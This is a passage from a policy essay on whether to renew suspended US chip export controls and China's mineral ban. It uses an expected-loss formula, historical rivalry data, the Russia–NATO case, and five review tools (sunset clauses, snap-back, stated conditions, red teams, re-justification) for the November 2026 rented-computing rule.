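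The 24 November extension is more informative, because by then Beijing knew about the American tightening. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi presented it as a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Global Times is a state newspaper, and less generous explanations are possible. The ban costs Chinese exporters sales. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad will also not know how much they have lost until BIS decides on licences, and Beijing may have preferred to keep its own ban in reserve until then. The extension was for two months, whereas the first suspension lasted a year.

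Unless the two governments act again, the American Affiliates Rule returns after 10 January and the Chinese mineral ban after 27 January. The licence deadline for data centres with Chinese clients falls three weeks later.

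## When keeping an old assumption pays, and how to build in review

Officials deciding whether to renew a control, or let a suspended one return, will learn little from how long it has lasted. An old control can be worth keeping even if war is unlikely, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that probably won't burn. Unlike insurance, though, a control can increase the danger it guards against.

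Suppose that a control costs a country c a year in lost sales, paperwork and strained relations. If the rival turns hostile, the country loses T without the control, but the control would avert L of that loss. The rival has a chance p of turning hostile in a given year. The control itself raises that chance by d, perhaps by convincing the rival's leaders that a conflict is coming anyway. The expected loss each year is then:

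without the control: pT

with the control: c + (p + d)(T − L)

The country should keep the control if doing so makes the expected loss smaller, which simplifies to:

pL > c + d(T − L)

The left side is the damage the control prevents, and the right side is its running cost plus the extra damage from the hostility it provokes.

To take an invented example, let T = 100, L = 40, c = 2 and p = 0.1. The control prevents an expected loss of 4 a year and costs 2, which leaves 2 to set against provocation. Each percentage point of d costs 0.6. The country should therefore keep the control unless d exceeds about 3.3 percentage points, which would raise the yearly chance of hostility from 10% to 13.3%. Other values give very different limits:

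| Chance of hostility (p) | Loss averted (L) | Most provocation (d) worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | None |
| 10% | 20 | None |
| 10% | 40 | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 40 | 10 points |
| 10% | 80 | 30 points |

Evasion weakens the case for a control. If smuggling and rented computing halve the loss that a chip control averts, from 40 to 20, the control no longer justifies any provocation, yet it may provoke the rival as much as before.

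The hardest quantity to estimate is d, because nobody can see what the rival would have done without the control. It can be negative. For example, a tank division may deter a rival from attacking, which strengthens the case for keeping the division.

The formula also leaves out how long it takes to restore a protection. A government can safely drop one if it would get enough warning of danger to rebuild it in time and would act on that warning. BIS can reimpose a licence requirement in a day, but it can't call back chips already shipped.

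### How often old rivalries come back

Research on long rivalries between states offers some help in estimating p. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl (1995) compared the dates when such rivalries began and ended with the dates of large political shocks, such as world wars, civil wars, territorial changes and the independence of new states. They found that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for both. A long rivalry therefore seldom ends without a large shock around the same time, but a shock doesn't guarantee an ending.

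The Soviet dissolution was such a shock, since it shifted the balance of power and created new states. No comparable shock preceded the trade truce of 2025, so that finding is a reason to doubt that the truce ended the rivalry between the United States and China.

Rivalries also end in different ways. *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026), an article for the US Army War College, takes its figures from a study of 139 rivalries since 1815. In 76 of them (55%), the two sides eased off while both could still compete. In 48, one side suffered a decisive defeat or collapsed, and in 15 one side conceded to avoid a war.

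Those figures don't show how often a rivalry returns after it seems to have ended. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, dates America's quiet period with China from 1972 to 1996 and the one with Russia from 1992 to 2007, and compares both to a disease in remission. That is two returns in 39 quiet years, or about 5% a year. At that rate the control in the example only breaks even, and any provocation makes it a net loss. Even so, a 5% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over ten years.

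The estimate is based on two rivalries that Echevarria mentions because they returned. Adding Germany and Japan, which have been friendly to the United States for about 80 years, would cut the rate to about 1%. But both had lost a war and lived under American occupation, so they are weak evidence about a rival that keeps its army and its own government. For Russia or China, 5% is probably closer than 1%.

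Echevarria concludes that the Pentagon should size its forces for China, Russia and Iran and not drop a rival that has gone quiet. He cites an estimate that rivals have fought roughly 80% of history's wars, but that doesn't show that most rivals are about to fight. Under his advice, the Pentagon would have planned against China in the 1980s, while Washington was selling it weapons. He also wants the United States to weaken its rivals' ability to compete, and accepts that a rival losing that ability too quickly might go to war, which is the risk d in the formula.

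### Russia as the hard case

After 1991 most European governments stopped preparing for a war with Russia. Germany cut its tanks from more than 4,000 in 1992 to about 340 in 2021, and its howitzers from more than 3,000 to 120, according to Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels. It saved an estimated €400 billion to €600 billion over three decades, so the cuts were reasonable if the danger had really gone.

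Restoring such forces is slow. In 2024 the Kiel Institute's *Germany is rearming too slowly to stand up to Russia* estimated that Germany, at its rate of buying at the time, would need about 15 years to regain its 2004 strength in combat aircraft, 40 years in tanks and 100 years in howitzers. A government can speed up its orders, but no plausible warning time would have covered delays this long.

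Sweden and Finland are a closer comparison, because they are neighbours and both stayed outside NATO throughout this period. *The Defence of Finland and Sweden* (Salonius-Pasternak, 2018) reports that Swedish leaders expected at least ten years' warning of any military threat. They cut the army's wartime strength by about 95% and the navy and air force by 70%, and sold or dismantled much of the infrastructure for national defence. In 2010 Sweden froze conscription after a parliamentary vote of 153 to 150. Its defence spending fell from 2.6% of GDP in 1990 to 1% in 2016.

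Russia seized Crimea in 2014, eight years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Sweden got most of the warning it had counted on. It rewrote its strategy in 2015 and brought back conscription in 2017, but funding followed more slowly. Officials calculated that a credible national defence would need 120,000 people, up from about 50,000, and more than double the €4.5 billion budget. In March 2018 the head of the armed forces warned that Sweden's already limited territorial defence would start to shrink without an immediate decision to add a billion euros over four years.

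Finland kept preparing for a Russian attack. Péria-Peigné (2026), in *Finland*, judges that its military model has perhaps changed less than any other in Europe since the Cold War. The country kept conscription, concern for food and energy supplies, and plans to protect civilians, although it cut personnel in 2008 and trained some units for missions abroad. Its peacetime forces are 11% of their wartime strength, according to OSW, a Polish research institute, because reservists make up the rest, which keeps c low. According to Salonius-Pasternak, 75% of Finns thought their country well prepared for an attack, compared with 13% of Swedes.

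Finland's choice meets the test for a real hedge, since its leaders had always treated a Russian attack as possible and organised the country for one. It is harder to say whether the choice was worthwhile, because Russia attacked neither country. Larger European armies might not have protected Ukraine either, as no NATO member had promised to defend it, but they would have left bigger stocks of weapons to send.

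### Whether the West helped to bring the hostility back

Goldgeier and Taylor (2025) argue in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* that the imperial beliefs of Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, drove the invasion of Ukraine. They say that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO when he decided to invade in 2021, and that the alliance was one irritant among many. If they are right, p was high whatever the West did, and governments were wrong to drop the old assumption.

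Person and McFaul (2022) reach a similar conclusion from the timing of Russian complaints. In *What Putin Fears Most*, they point out that Moscow had once acknowledged Ukraine's right to join NATO, and that it objected more loudly after democratic breakthroughs in former Soviet countries. They think Putin feared that a democratic Ukraine would set an example for Russians.

Scholars on the other side think that d in the formula was large. Admitting eastern European countries to NATO was partly a hedge against Russia's return, and they believe it helped produce that danger. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that the crisis over Ukraine was the West's fault. *Putin's Preventive War*, a 2025 essay in *International Security*, examines the invasion as a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its position to get worse. If that theory is right, Russia's foreign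 policy establishment would have seen the growing prospect of Ukraine joining NATO as a threat.

In *What Putin Fights For*, Doris and Graham argue that Putin and the Russian elite saw the spread of democracy and NATO as one Western effort to contain Russia, and that halting NATO's expansion might have changed what Putin did. Some American officials have said things that support this view. Responsible Statecraft, an opinion magazine critical of American foreign policy, quotes Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia, saying that NATO's enlargement to Ukraine and Georgia was always obviously "a provocation for Putin".

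*Plan Z*, an article published by Marine Corps University, examines four issues on which a Russia seeking security would behave differently from one with other aims. On all four, it finds the evidence hard to reconcile with a government mainly seeking security. *NATO Expansion or Putin's Psyche* reports no evidence that Kremlin leaders thought a large conventional attack on Russia likely, or even possible, in the foreseeable future.

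Finland's accession to NATO in April 2023 was an imperfect test of whether Russia went to war because it feared NATO on its border. Accession more than doubled the alliance's border with Russia, adding 1,340 kilometres, and Péria-Peigné describes the Russian reaction as weak. If that fear had caused the war, Moscow should have reacted more strongly. But the Russian army was busy in Ukraine by then, and Moscow has long cared more about Ukraine than about Finland.

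There is strong evidence that Russia did not fear invasion, but this does not reduce d to zero, because a government can turn hostile out of resentment at losing influence without expecting an attack. *NATO Expansion or Putin's Psyche* finds that several other Western policies, some of them non-military, angered the Russian elite at least as much as enlargement did. Goldgeier and Taylor accept that enlargement helped worsen relations. Estimating d is also separate from assigning blame, since a policy can raise the chance of an unjustified attack.

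NATO enlargement probably increased the danger, though much less than Putin's aims in Ukraine did. The old assumption was therefore worth keeping in some form, but its value depended on how countries acted on it. For three decades, Finland quietly kept an army designed to fight Russia and stayed out of the alliance, which gave it a lot of protection with little provocation. Larger NATO members extended the promise of Article 5 eastwards while cutting the forces behind it, so they got less protection for whatever provocation enlargement caused.

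The same calculation applies to rearmament now. In *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and the Resulting Nuclear Paradox*, Goldstein (2022) warned that because Russia's conventional forces had proved weak, a Western build-up might push Moscow to rely more on nuclear weapons.

### Five tools for forcing a review

**Sunset clauses** end a measure on a fixed date unless its supporters persuade legislators to renew it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress used section 215 of the Patriot Act to give the FBI wider powers to demand business records, and set them to expire in 2005. It renewed them several times. They lapsed briefly in 2015, and Congress restored them only in a law that also ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In March 2020 the two houses failed to agree on another renewal, and the powers expired.

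The deadline forced one real reform and eventually ended the measure. But this happened in large part because of a quarrel over surveillance of Trump's 2016 campaign, and had little to do with any finding that terrorism had receded. A sunset clause can remove a useful measure because legislators are deadlocked, or achieve nothing, as with the Caesar Act in December 2024.

**Suspension with automatic return.** Governments can offer relief more readily if they know they can withdraw it. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it let any participant in the agreement start a 30-day process by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions would return at the end of that period unless the Council voted to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions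 returned a month later.

Russia and China could not stop sanctions on Iran from returning, but they joined Iran in calling the return invalid, which made the sanctions harder to enforce. The prospect of sanctions returning automatically also discourages investors, who may lose their money when the relief ends. Officials can also extend a suspension without a review. For example, in its November notice on the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a new date and cited its legal powers, but did not assess Chinese conduct.

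Controls can be tied to stated conditions for ending them. The 1986 American sanctions law against South Africa's apartheid government listed five conditions for ending most of its measures, including freeing Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, legalising banned parties and repealing two named racial laws. South Africa's parliament repealed the last of those laws in June 1991, and President Bush ended the sanctions about three weeks later, on 10 July. Critics objected that some political prisoners were still in jail.

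The lag was short because the conditions were specific and the president could end the sanctions by finding that South Africa had met them. Jackson–Vanik also had a clear condition, but a presidential finding could not permanently release Russia from it. Conditions also fail when they are not updated as the danger changes. For example, China could free every political prisoner and its army could still worry the Pentagon.

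**Outside red teams.** A red team's job is to attack an organisation's conclusions. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outsiders led by the historian Richard Pipes write its own estimate of Soviet strategic aims. The panel, known as Team B, complained that CIA analysts counted weapons and neglected intentions, which is close to what Yarhi-Milo later found. It concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority, and expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235.

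Team B failed to check exaggeration because its members already thought the CIA was too trusting of the Soviet Union. Whoever appoints a review panel can largely determine its conclusions. It would be better to appoint people who disagree with each other, ask them for probabilities and score their forecasts afterwards, as Tetlock did.

**Mandatory re-justification** requires an official to show, on a schedule or when something goes wrong, that a measure is still needed. Under the American Nunn–McCurdy law, a weapons programme whose costs rise far enough above plan must end unless the Defence Secretary certifies that it is essential and no cheaper alternative would do the job. The Sentinel nuclear missile programme reached that point in 2024. The Pentagon reviewed the alternatives, found that the estimated cost had risen 81% to about $141 billion, and certified the programme in July.

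The review produced a public cost estimate, but the department that wanted the missile also judged the case for it. Re-justification can be even more perfunctory, as in the one-sentence renewals of the Iran emergency. It can also be required only for changing a policy, and not for keeping it. Under the 1997 law on computer exports, the president had to justify raising the speed limit to Congress and then wait 180 days, but could leave the limit alone without justification as computers got faster.

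### What the tools would look like in a chip control

The November 2026 rule on rented computing would be a good place to try these tools, because BIS can still revise it after reading public comments. The clauses below are illustrations, and their numbers are invented except for the existing threshold of 12 million.

| Tool | Clause | Loosens if | Tightens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Licence requirements for the five added countries end after three years | BIS cannot show that a country's buyers still divert chips | BIS documents new diversion and renews the requirement with a lower threshold |
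| Suspension with automatic return | BIS suspends the requirement for one country, a year at a time | Three clean years turn the suspension into a repeal | Inspectors confirm the diversion of 1,000 chips, and the requirement returns within 30 days |
| Stated conditions | The threshold of 12 million depends on Chinese production and use | Chinese factories sell comparable chips in large numbers | Investigators trace weapons work to rented chips |
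| Outside red team | A mixed panel with access to secret files estimates p, L and d every two years | It finds that the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking more than it slows Chinese AI | It finds that evasion hides a growing military benefit |
| Re-justification | BIS reports each year on refusals, lost sales and military use | BIS misses the deadline or has no evidence, and the licence becomes a simple notification | The evidence shows that approved customers work for the army |

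Most of these conditions change a term in the formula. L falls if Chinese chips match American ones, because buyers who can't rent American chips will use Chinese ones. It also falls over time if the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Signs of weapons work raise the estimate of the damage that controls could prevent.

BIS would have some of the evidence it needs. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). BIS could compare those records with its own investigations and publish totals without naming customers.

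### The objection that published conditions invite gaming

Critics can fairly object that a rival could use a published condition to qualify for relief without changing. A Chinese developer could send its military work through an unlisted subsidiary, keep its records clean for three years and then resume its old practices. Companies already design around published limits, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800 chips. A developer that wanted 7,000 H100s could try to stay under the November threshold by renting 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, since 700 chips score about 11 million. Splitting the work this way would make training a large model harder, but it would still be workable for some purposes.

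The conditions for revising a threat assumption should be hard to fake. In terms of Bayes' rule, a hostile government should be much less likely to meet them than a reformed one. Gorbachev's troop cuts met this standard, because even a government that only wanted to look peaceful would have had to withdraw its tanks. A Chinese promise to keep civilian chips away from the army would be nearly worthless as evidence. Letting inspectors make unannounced visits to count the chips in a data centre would be stronger evidence.

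BIS could also publish the standard and keep its detection methods secret, just as police forces announce the speed limit but not where every patrol car will be. If the standard itself were secret, a rival would have little reason to change its behaviour because it couldn't find out what would earn relief, and the agency could always decide that nobody had met its conditions.

Officials can game conditions too. Someone who wants to keep a control permanently can demand proof that China has given up all military ambitions, which no large country could provide. One safeguard is to test a draft condition on a past case before adopting it. The condition is too strict if the Soviet Union would have been no closer to meeting it in April 1990 than in 1985, and too loose if Moscow could have met it in 1985 with a speech.

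The procedure for acting on a condition needs the same care. If controls tighten automatically but loosen only when a committee agrees unanimously, as with removal from the Entity List, they will still tend to stay in place. It would be fairer for the same officials to decide on both tightening and loosening, by the same majority and deadline. A higher bar for loosening makes sense where a mistake would be very hard to reverse, as with the release of large numbers of advanced chips, provided the officials who set it write down what mistake they fear.
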